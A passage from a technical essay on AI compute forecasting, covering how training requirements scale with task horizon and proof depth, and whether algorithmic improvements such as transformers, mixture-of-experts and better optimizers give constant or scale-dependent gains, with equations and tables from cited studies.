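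Here d₀ is the number of dimensions at a horizon of zero, Λ₊ is the total rate at which nearby states move apart, and ε is a precision level. As h increases, d* rises and both exponents shrink.

If Λ₊ is constant, d* rises linearly with h, so the data requirement grows exponentially with the horizon. Reducing the data term to a target δ takes (B/δ)^(d*/2) data points. With B/δ = 10, that is 100 data points at d* = 4, 10,000 at d* = 8 and a million at d* = 12. Each fixed increase in the horizon multiplies the data requirement by the same factor, rather than adding a fixed amount as in Hilton and colleagues' affine law. The floor, L∞, also depends on the horizon, so a given accuracy may become unreachable with any amount of compute.

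The researchers tested the theory with 300 training runs on three simulated chaotic systems, all versions of two simple models by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. When they forced a network to pass its information through a single number, the predicted exponent was 4 and the measured one was 4.52, which supports the link between dimension and exponent. The intended applications are in biology, such as predicting how cells respond when an experimenter alters them.

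This may apply only partly to an agent doing a long job. A forecaster who predicts a chaotic system 1,000 steps ahead gets no new information along the way, so early errors grow. An agent sees the result of each step and can adjust, just as a driver can finish a long trip without predicting the traffic in the last mile. The theory seems most relevant to decisions that must be right from the start, such as where to build a factory. A year-long project includes some of these decisions, but nobody has measured how much of its difficulty comes from them.

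### Proofs of increasing depth

The closest experiment on language models uses logic puzzles. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to pick which one of four statements follows from a list of facts and rules with made-up words. The depth of a puzzle is the number of levels in the proof. For each depth, they trained a separate copy of the model by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the correct final answer, and counted the training steps it needed to solve 90% of new puzzles.

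The number of steps grew as a power of depth. The exponent was 1.05 when the puzzles used only "if-then" rules, and it rose as the researchers added "and", "not", "or" and finally "for all". It also depended on which puzzles the model practiced on. The table gives the exponents for several setups. At tenfold annual growth, a tenfold increase in depth would add a number of years equal to the exponent.

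| Rules in the puzzles | Practice puzzles | Exponent | Extra training for ten times the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If-then" only | All depths mixed | 1.05 | 11 times |
| With "and" | Shallow first, then deeper | 1.33 | 21 times |
| With "and" | All depths mixed | 1.70 | 50 times |
| With "and" | Deepest only | 2.36 | 230 times |
| All five types | Shallow first, then deeper | 2.30 | 200 times |
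| All five types | All depths mixed | 2.60 | 400 times |

These figures understate the growth in compute because deeper puzzles have longer texts and answers. When compute is measured in FLOP, the exponent for mixed practice is 1.44 rather than 1.05 with the simplest rules, and 3.12 rather than 2.60 with all five types.

Even the simplest puzzles therefore needed more than a linear increase in compute, and richer rules changed the exponent. Hilton and colleagues found no such effect of difficulty in their games. But a game's hard mode requires most of the same visual skills as its easy mode, while a puzzle with "or" requires a kind of reasoning that "if-then" puzzles don't.

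Wang and colleagues also compared the power law with an exponential, and the power law fitted better for every set of rules. For the puzzles with all five types, it explained 99.8% of the variation and the exponential 96.4%. Going from 14 levels, the deepest of those puzzles, to 140 would multiply the training by 400 under the power law and by about 2.5×10¹⁷ under the exponential, a difference of nearly 15 years at tenfold annual growth. The exponential already overshot at the largest depths tested, which is a good reason to prefer the power law near those depths, but a tenfold extrapolation is much less certain.

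The setup may also have favored a power law. A model that guesses among four statements is right a quarter of the time, so it earns some reward however deep the proof is. Motwani and colleagues' proof of exponential growth depends on success becoming exponentially rare in long chains, which cannot happen here. The count also covers only the last stage of training, because it starts from a model that has already learned language and some reasoning.

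### Curricula, transfer and a test for agents

This mixed evidence fits the doubts Villalobos raised in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* about basing numerical forecasts on the horizon. The hypothesis also requires the exponent on model size to be the same for all tasks. He argued that many published exponents are probably wrong, even though some of the best teams in the field measured them, which suggests that a task's horizon would also be very hard to measure accurately. Curricula and transfer from other tasks further weaken the link between horizon and compute.

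In the logic puzzles with "and" rules, starting on shallow puzzles lowered the exponent from 2.36 to 1.33 compared with practicing only the deepest ones. The factor by which this reduces the training requirement grows about elevenfold with each tenfold increase in depth, so no single correction factor for curricula would work at every depth. Transfer to deeper puzzles was limited. With all five types of rule, the models trained on the deepest puzzles did no better than guessing at about three times their training depth.

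Training on short tasks may also reduce the need for long examples without reducing compute. Motwani and colleagues tried curricula with the same total number of math problems but different shares of long chains. A moderate shift toward short chains gave similar accuracy on long ones, but the model had to process more text in total before it stopped improving. This trade would suit a developer with few long examples, but a forecast of training compute would have to include the extra processing.

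Villalobos proposed splitting training into phases, each with its own horizon, and estimating each phase's compute separately. Pretraining on text would have a horizon of one token, and later training on human feedback would have a longer one. To test this, researchers could train a model on one concrete task using several methods or different reward delays. He considered such experiments relatively simple but had not run them.

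A convincing test on language-model agents would need tasks that differ only in length, like those in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. It is easy to introduce other differences by accident. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) compares tasks of 4, 8 and 16 steps, but the longer tasks also give the agent more and larger files and results to track, and the design cannot separate the effect of this from the effect of length. The number of complete examples also differs, since 800 example actions make up 200 four-step tasks but only 50 sixteen-step ones.

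Researchers also have to lengthen the task itself, which is different from giving an agent more time. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the maximum number of steps an agent could take on a fixed set of tasks. Success rose at first and then leveled off, while the resources needed for training kept growing. These results help developers choose a step limit, but they don't show how training requirements grow with task length.

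Forecasters also cannot assume that the noise term in the digit task carries over to other tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a review of how agents learn which actions earned a reward, points out that the variance also depends on how the actions are related and on what the agent encounters, so there is no universal multiplier based on horizon alone. A test would have to measure the total compute used at each task length, including any practice on shorter tasks, and repeat this for several model sizes, both with frequent rewards and with rewards given only at the end.

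The task lengths would also have to cover a wide range. Suppose a task of h steps requires 100 + h units of training, so tasks of 4, 8 and 16 steps require 104, 108 and 116. An exponential fitted to the first two measurements predicts 116.5 at 16 steps, which no realistic experiment could distinguish from 116. At 1,000 steps, the affine function gives 1,100 units and the exponential gives about 1.25 million.

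## Training experiments on algorithmic progress: constant speed-ups and changed exponents

The experiments so far keep the training algorithm fixed and vary the task. Algorithms also improve, and a forecaster has to decide whether an improvement reduces the training requirement by the same factor for every task or by a larger factor for harder ones. Bio Anchors assumes the factor is the same for every task. Researchers can test this assumption by training old and new algorithms at several scales and checking whether the gap between them changes.

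Suppose a task of difficulty d requires A·b^d units of compute, so that each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the requirement by b. A developer with a budget C can then reach

d = log(C/A) / log b

Dividing A by s raises the highest difficulty a budget can reach by log s/log b, whatever the budget, while lowering b to b′ multiplies that difficulty by log b/log b′. Suppose b is 10, today's budget is just enough for difficulty zero, and compute grows tenfold a year. A task of difficulty 10 is then ten years away. Dividing A by 10 shortens the wait to nine years, and lowering b to the square root of 10 shortens it to five. The same reduction in b shortens the wait for a task of difficulty 20 from twenty years to ten.

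An algorithm can change the base of an exponential, as alpha-beta pruning does in game-playing programs. A program that looks d moves ahead, with b legal moves at each turn, has to examine b^d positions. Alpha-beta pruning abandons a line of play as soon as the opponent has a reply that makes it worse than an alternative the program has already found. It always picks a move as good as the full search would. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it needs only about b^(d/2) positions, so the same computer can look twice as far ahead. With 35 legal moves per turn, typical of chess, pruning then reduces the number of positions by a factor of about 1,200 when looking four moves ahead and 1.5 million when looking eight ahead. A computer ten times as fast adds only about two thirds of a move to the unpruned search.

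### What it costs to halve the loss

The scaling law for text has the same structure. If the reducible loss is k·C^(−γ), halving it n times multiplies the compute requirement by 2^(n/γ), so the number of halvings corresponds to difficulty and the base is 2^(1/γ). An algorithm that lowers k acts like one that divides A, while an algorithm that raises γ lowers the base. Raising γ from 0.10 to 0.125 reduces the compute multiplier for each halving from 1,024 to 256.

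| Halvings of the reducible loss | Compute multiplier, γ = 0.10 | Compute multiplier, γ = 0.125 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 256 | 4 times |
| 2 | about 1 million | about 66,000 | 16 times |
| 3 | about 1.1 billion | about 17 million | 64 times |

At tenfold annual growth, the better exponent brings the first halving forward by seven months and the third by 22.

Researchers usually compare algorithms by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one. Suppose the old algorithm has constants k₁ and γ₁, the new one has k₂ and γ₂, and both have the same floor. They reach the same loss when k₁·C₁^(−γ₁) = k₂·C₂^(−γ₂), so the gain is

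C₁/C₂ = (k₁/k₂)^(1/γ₁) · C₂^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

The gain is constant if the exponents are equal, because the last factor is then 1. If they differ, the improvement is scale-dependent, and the gain varies as a power of the compute used. In the example, it grows as C₂^0.25, or about 1.8-fold for every tenfold increase in compute.

A scale-dependent improvement can look like steady algorithmic progress long after the algorithm has stopped changing. If a developer adopts the better exponent once and then only increases compute fivefold a year, its efficiency relative to the old algorithm still rises about 1.5-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, describes a similar case in which a single switch in 2018 appears as a further tenfold improvement by 2025. If compute growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, apparent algorithmic progress would slow to about 1.26-fold a year.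 Forecasters who treat the two rates as independent would miss the slowdown in algorithmic progress.

### From LSTMs to transformers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to separate constant gains from scale-dependent ones. The team rebuilt older language models and trained them alongside a modern one. Before 2017, strong language models were often LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. A transformer can access all earlier tokens directly.

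The researchers began with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most components mattered little. Moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range had the largest effect, a factor of 1.87. The choice of optimizer, the rule for adjusting the parameters, made a difference of 1.67 times. The factor was 1.44 for a newer way of encoding word positions, 1.17 for a newer activation function, and less than 1.05 for different learning-rate schedules.

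Together, these gains were smaller than the product of the individual gains. When the researchers reverted four components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.55 expected from the individual results. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product of the individual gains was 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributes. A forecaster who multiplies published speed-ups will overestimate progress for the same reason.

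They then trained each type of model at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. With the floor of the loss set at 1.9, the fitted exponents on compute were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the transformer with older components and 0.067 for the LSTM. At these exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with the modern transformer and 31,000 times with the LSTM. The compute-equivalent gain from LSTM to transformer was 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5. The second figure involves some extrapolation, because the largest LSTM run used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, which corresponds to a reducible loss of about 2.9 on the fitted curve, and reaching 2.5 would take about eight times as much compute. At 2.9 the fits imply a gain of about 15, so the gain roughly doubled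 within the range of the experiments. These runs are the study's most direct evidence that changing the architecture can change the exponent.

Gundlach and colleagues treat the two transformers as having the same exponent. The difference of 0.004 is small, but if it were real, it would nearly double the gain over six orders of magnitude.

### Extrapolating the gap to 2023

The largest transformers in the study took roughly 2×10¹⁷ FLOP to train, judging by their size and data. To explain historical progress, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to a 2023 budget of 1.3×10²² FLOP, nearly five orders of magnitude larger. At that budget, they attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 to a later correction in how developers balanced model size against data, and 2.6 to everything else they counted, for a combined factor of about 3,360. The first two changes, which depend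 on scale, account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale, used because the factors multiply. The same calculation at 10¹⁶ FLOP gives a total of only about 20, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law over a decade.

The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from historical models for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, errors in their exponents or many small innovations could explain the difference.

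Larger figures from an earlier version of the study still circulate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, quotes a total of 21,400, and a summary by MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the study, gives the scale-dependent share as 91%. The earlier version extrapolated to a larger 2025 budget, 2×10²³ FLOP. With the revised exponents, that budget would raise the total from 3,360 to only about 8,000, so the estimates have also come down.

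The result depends heavily on the difference between the two exponents. If that difference is 25% larger or smaller, and the LSTM's curve still matches the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The two ends differ by nearly two orders of magnitude, or almost two years of tenfold annual growth. If the coefficient stays fixed instead, the range is 17 to 2.16 million. As with Bio Anchors' formula for data, the wider range includes curves that miss the measured values. In all these cases, the scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress.

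The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001, so the larger uncertainties come from other sources. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might improve the LSTM's exponent. But the study used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers are especially good at using long contexts, so longer passages might have widened the gap. Exponents also depend on the text and the tokenizer. Hoffmann and colleagues' transformer exponent, 0.154, is further from this study's transformer exponent, 0.093, than the LSTM's is. A forecaster therefore shouldn't combine an exponent from one study with a coefficient from another.

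If most gains are scale-dependent, the measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the algorithm chosen as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers of the same design. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant, so there is no measured progress against that baseline.

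### A correction that became more valuable with scale

The smaller of the two scale-dependent changes is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing model size as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, where C is training compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow at about the same rate. Later work traced the 2020 recommendation to small models, a parameter count that left out part of the network, and a warm-up period that was the same length for every run.

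Gundlach and colleagues estimated the value of the correction with algebra rather than new training runs. They assumed that Hoffmann and colleagues' law is correct, then calculated the loss a developer would get by following the 2020 rule and the compute the best split would need to reach the same loss. Their formula gives these gains.

| Compute spent under the 2020 rule (FLOP) | Gain from the correct split |
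|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.07 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.01 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |
| 10²⁶ | 130 |

The two rules almost coincide near 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the gap between them grows on either side. The underlying law has the same exponents at every scale, but the 2020 rule moves away from the best allocation of compute under that law. The gain from correcting the rule therefore depends on scale, but it isn't a simple change of exponent. It approaches a power law, growing roughly as C^0.5, only at very large budgets, where lack of data dominates the loss.

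The table also suggests why the error lasted two years. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs. A forecaster who had measured the gain at 10²⁰ FLOP would have found a speed-up of only 20%. How much the correction contributed historically is uncertain because it isn't clear which developers followed the 2020 rule. The gain is also available only once, when a developer starts splitting compute correctly.

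### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Gundlach and colleagues did not test this design. They assumed it gives a constant gain of 2 over an ordinary "dense" transformer, which uses all of its parameters on every token.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gain that grows with scale. The team at Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. At every compute budget from 10¹⁸ to 3×10²⁰ FLOP, the models that activated the smallest share of their experts did best, and their advantage over dense models increased with the budget. The fitted law predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its experts. To check this, the team trained a sparse model that uses 0.85 billion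 of its 17.5 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute.

This test confirms the size of the gain at one budget, but the evidence that the gain grows with compute comes from the smaller runs. The fitted coefficients imply that the gain for this design rises by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continued, the gain would rise from 7 at 10²² FLOP to about 18 at 10²⁶, which would bring forecast dates forward by a further five months at tenfold annual growth.

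Other results differ on both points. Forethought cites an estimate of a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP, which also grows with scale. But *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) reports that the first joint study of model size and number of experts, by Clark and colleagues in 2022, found diminishing returns as models grew. That study used a fixed dataset, so its larger models had no additional data to learn from. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants. The gain seems to depend on how developers increase the data and the number of experts as they scale up, so forecasters can't use a single compute-equivalent gain for mixture of experts.

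### Whether architecture can change the exponent

For years the usual view was that a new architecture or optimizer changes only the constants in a scaling law. Gundlach and colleagues trace this view to a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues and a 2022 study of machine translation by Bansal and colleagues, both of which reported little change in the exponents. Droppo and Elibol had already reported an exception in 2021, finding that transformers scaled better than LSTMs at modeling speech.

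In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) defend a newer version of the usual view, limited to today's language models. They argue that general mechanisms fix these models' exponents, so that loss falls with the cube root of training time and in inverse proportion to the network's width and depth, for a wide range of data and architectures. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on the coefficients. This could be true of transformers even if LSTMs scale differently, and Liu and Gore allow that a different kind of network might belong to a class with better exponents.

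However, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report better exponents from changes to the transformer. Their best method, which starts training with a shallower network and adds layers partway through, had a compute-equivalent gain of 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP. A simpler change, which rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back an early representation of the text, had a gain of 1.25. They tuned each architecture separately, and a final run with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit matched the predicted curve. At that scale, the gain from adding layers was 1.8, and they project a gain of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

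They report that this final model, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 from 2020 using about a twentieth of the compute. Most of that difference must come from other improvements since 2020, because the gain over an ordinary transformer at the same budget is only a factor of 1.8. Even the projected gain of 2.7 would bring a forecast date forward by just five months at tenfold annual growth. A changed exponent therefore doesn't always make a large difference over the range of budgets that matters to a forecaster.

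Small changes in exponents are also easy to miss. The gain Chen and colleagues found rose by only 16% over roughly an order of magnitude of compute, and poor tuning can hide an effect of that size. They suggest that earlier studies of similar methods missed it because those studies did not tune each architecture for every compute budget. Reports of unchanged exponents are good evidence against a difference as large as the one between LSTMs and transformers, but much weaker evidence against one this small.

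The effect of an algorithmic improvement may also depend on the task. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites theoretical work by Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan comparing networks that learn new internal features with networks that keep their initial ones. Learning features improved the exponents on hard targets but made little difference where the initial features already suited the target. If this carries over to language models, the same algorithmic improvement would reduce the training requirement by a constant factor for some tasks and by a growing factor for others.

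### Optimizers and data filters whose advantage shrinks

Some improvements become less useful with scale. Many newer optimizers are claimed to train language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard optimizer. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned eleven optimizers and compared them on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that many of the claimed speed-ups came from badly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. The best optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW for the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast for the largest. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon, one of the leading newer optimizers, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

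The speed-up from the best optimizers depended on the amount of data as well as model size, and at a fixed model size it grew with more data. A forecaster who measures scale by compute alone would therefore get different trends depending on whether developers use that compute for larger models or longer training.

Other researchers disagree that the advantage shrinks. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that Muon and related optimizers keep their advantage if developers correctly adjust settings such as the learning rate as models grow. Chen and colleagues put Muon's gain at about 40% across scales with such adjustments. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports a group of optimizers whose advantage over AdamW increases with scale, to a factor of about 1.4.

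The choice of fitting method may hide a change in the exponent. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) takes the exponents from a reference optimizer, usually AdamW, and refits only the scale factors for the others. This makes the fits more stable, but it assumes that all the optimizers share the same exponents, so it can't detect a difference. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, let the exponents vary in a simplified model where only the last layer learns. On data with statistics like those of natural language, the exponent on model size was 0.16 with a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 with a stand-in for Muon. They leave open whether this difference carries over to large language models, and Wen and colleagues' results suggest that it may not.

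This dispute matters less for forecasts than the one about LSTMs. With tenfold annual growth, a constant speed-up of 1.4 brings every date forward by less than two months. The speed-up would become important only if it kept growing over many orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that it does.

Filtering training data can go from helping a model to hurting it as compute grows. Developers usually discard most of the web text they collect and keep what looks best. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared filtered and unfiltered versions of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. In its smallest experiments, on a pool of 670 million tokens, the unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute. With little compute, a model can process only a small part of the text, so it benefits from seeing the best part. With a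 lot of compute, it has to repeat the filtered text many times, and a large enough model can learn something from the text that filtering discards.

The compute at which unfiltered text overtakes a standard filtered version rises quickly with the size of the pool. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that this will happen at around 10³⁰ FLOP. They put the largest pretraining runs at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, so at fivefold annual growth, developers would reach that point in a little under five years. The prediction is extrapolated from pools of at most 10 billion tokens, 24,000 times smaller than the full one, but it is a reason not to assume that a gain measured at today's scale will last. If the prediction holds, a filter that doubles efficiency now would eventually make the training requirement larger than it would be without the filter.

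Data selection might also change the functional form. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Sorscher and colleagues that the loss can fall exponentially with the amount of data, rather than as a power law, if researchers have the right measure for choosing which examples to keep. Each halving of the reducible loss would then take a fixed additional amount of data instead of a fixed multiple. In practice the differences between datasets have been modest, and most of the older web datasets in one large comparison were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

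### Reinforcement learning recipes and ceilings

Pretraining experiments compare algorithms by their loss, which has the same floor for all of them if they train on the same data. In reinforcement learning, different algorithms can level off at different points. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring this, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that was learning to solve math problems. They fitted the share of new problems it solved with an S-shaped curve:

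R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. In one experiment, doing the network's final calculation step at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A different loss function also raised the ceiling substantially.

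A higher ceiling is more valuable than any speed-up when a task requires a success rate near the old ceiling. Suppose two recipes both start at a success rate of 0.25 and have the same C_mid and a B of 2, but one has a ceiling of 0.52 and the other 0.61. The first needs 1.5 times as much compute as the second to reach 0.45, 2.3 times as much to reach 0.50, and 4.4 times as much to reach 0.515. At 0.52 the compute-equivalent gain becomes infinite, because the first recipe cannot reach that rate with any amount of compute.

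The effect of a change on the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best options and then reverted them one at a time, most versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in efficiency. Higher precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this test, though it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. As in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, a component's value in one setup poorly predicted its value in another.

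Some performance ceilings rise with more resources. Raising the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed the model's early progress but improved its final performance, and larger batches had the same effect. The larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. A recipe that looks worse in a short, small experiment can therefore be the better choice for a long run. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning as a whole is scale-dependent, since it needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, but notes that nobody has measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes with scale.

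The ceiling is partly an assumption about functional form. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, at budgets far beyond most developers' runs. Before then, a law in which the success rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute fits as well as the S-shaped curve, and both explain more than 99% of the variation on average. Extrapolations from both were reliable for up to twice the compute on math problems, but less reliable on coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues' own checks extended their curves by a factor of two to three. For a target success rate of 0.7, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 0.61 gives no date, while the logarithmic law gives a finite one.

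## What records of past models say about the form of algorithmic progress

Gundlach and colleagues retrained small versions of old models and found that the exponent had changed. Public records cover hundreds of models trained over more than a decade, some far larger than any in those experiments. The best-known analysis of these records tested for changing exponents and judged the effect negligible. Past models are poorly suited to testing for such changes, however, so the apparent conflict with the experiments may not be real.

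### Why compute and release date are hard to separate

To measure algorithmic progress from past models, researchers collect each model's loss on a standard test, its training compute C and its release date t. In the simplest version, they then fit

log(reducible loss) = a − γ·log C − δ·t

where γ is the scaling exponent, δ is the yearly fall at constant compute and a is a constant. A year of better algorithms reduces the loss as much as multiplying compute by e^(δ/γ), so this factor is the estimated yearly speed-up. If γ and δ are both 0.1, for example, algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient each year.

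The formula assumes that γ never changes. This assumption is hard to check because training budgets have risen steadily, so newer models usually use more compute. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to transformers, with the exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and then only increase compute fourfold a year. The reducible loss then falls by about 12% a year. A regression that keeps the LSTM exponent can fit these models perfectly by including a 1.7-fold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, even though algorithms have not improved since the switch.

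Models trained with unusual amounts of compute for their year would show which explanation is right, but few exist. A model trained with a hundredth of the compute of a typical model from the same year should have a reducible loss 36% higher if the exponent is 0.067 and 53% higher if it is 0.093. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Progress*, a discussion of an earlier study of image classifiers, methods for training large models often do worse than older ones at small scale, and there is little incentive to make them work well with small amounts of compute.

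### The test for changing exponents

For *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and could use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. They measured loss on two sets of Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. Their formula has separate terms for the number of parameters N and the amount of data D, like Hoffmann and colleagues' law, and lets the effective amount of each grow exponentially with time:

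L = A·(N·e^(pt))^(−α) + B·(D·e^(qt))^(−β)

Here p and q are the yearly rates of progress. The researchers usually left out the floor because their data determined it poorly. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3). Their 22,000-fold total comes from extending the trend over many years, and they note that no gain of even 10,000-fold appears among the models in their data.

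They compared different formulas by repeatedly leaving out one model, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing loss.

| What the formula allows | Lowest average squared error |
|---|---|
| Yearly speed-up, fixed exponents (preferred) | 0.049 |
| Yearly speed-up and drifting exponents | 0.049 |
| Yearly speed-up, separate exponents for transformers | 0.050 |
| Drifting exponents only | 0.063 |
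| No algorithmic progress | 0.063 |

Allowing the exponents to drift did not improve the predictions, and a model with drift as its only form of progress predicted about as badly as a model with no progress. The coefficients that control the drift were also small, around 0.001 to 0.01. The researchers concluded that this form of progress was negligible.

The results are good evidence that drifting exponents alone cannot explain the record. They are weaker evidence that the exponents stayed fixed, since a formula that combines drift with a yearly speed-up predicts just as well. The small coefficients don't show whether the exponents stayed fixed either. The exponents depend on the logarithm of the year. If this means the calendar year, the logarithm rises by only 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so even a large coefficient would barely change the exponents. If it means years since 2012, a coefficient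 of 0.01 adds 0.024 by 2023, which is more than half of the fitted data exponent of about 0.04.

The experiments also found a jump between two architectures rather than a gradual drift. The formula with separate exponents for transformers is the closest test of this, and its slightly worse predictions are evidence against a large difference. But the transformers in the record are also the newer models and mostly the larger ones, so the regression has to separate the effects of architecture, date and scale.

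The researchers estimated the transformer's contribution with another formula, in which the transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage. The compute-equivalent gain is 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The gain barely grows with compute because the formula gives both architectures the same exponents. Gundlach and colleagues let the exponents differ and got a gain of about 77 at 2017 compute levels.

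A later test also lacked precision. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) relates scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, to the logarithm of compute, and lets the slope differ between periods from late 2022 onward. Every later period had a steeper slope than the first, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The slope was 0.642 in the first period and 0.128, or 20%, higher in the next. Since the standard error of the first slope alone is 0.252, the test could easily miss a change of that size. Transformers had already replaced LSTMs by late 2022, so the jump that Gundlach and colleagues found would not appear in these data.

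### Whitfill's argument about bias

Whitfill (2025) argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the regressions may also get the exponent wrong. Some developers have better algorithms than others in the same year and choose their budgets knowing this, but Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all developers' algorithms are equally good in a given year. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the regression attributes to data some gains that came from algorithms, and the estimated speed-up is too low. If they use less data because they can stay ahead without it, the estimate is too high.

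Whitfill simulated this using the actual dataset sizes and dates. With true progress set at 45% a year, the regression gave 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to guess.

Theory doesn't determine which bias is more likely, but one comparison suggests that the published speed-up is too high. The record of past models gives a data exponent of about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37, according to Whitfill. Since the speed-up depends on δ/γ, an exponent nine times too small would make the growth rate nine times too high. Correcting it would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. Using Hoffmann and colleagues' original exponent of 0.28 would instead lengthen it by a factor of seven. Whitfill calls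 this a first-pass estimate, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. But Ho described the criticism in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

The argument is about the speed of algorithmic progress, but it also weakens the test of the form that progress takes. If a regression's estimate of the exponent may be off by a factor of seven or nine, the regression is unlikely to detect a change of 40%, which is roughly the difference between LSTMs and transformers. The most plausible way to reconcile the two kinds of evidence is that the exponent changed but the record is too confounded to show it. Whitfill recommends experiments in which the researchers themselves assign the compute and the algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues did this, though only for small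 models.

### A line that shifts or a line that tilts

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces the loss with a capability score that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated from 38 benchmarks. They modeled the score as a straight line in the logarithm of training compute F:

capability = k·log F + b

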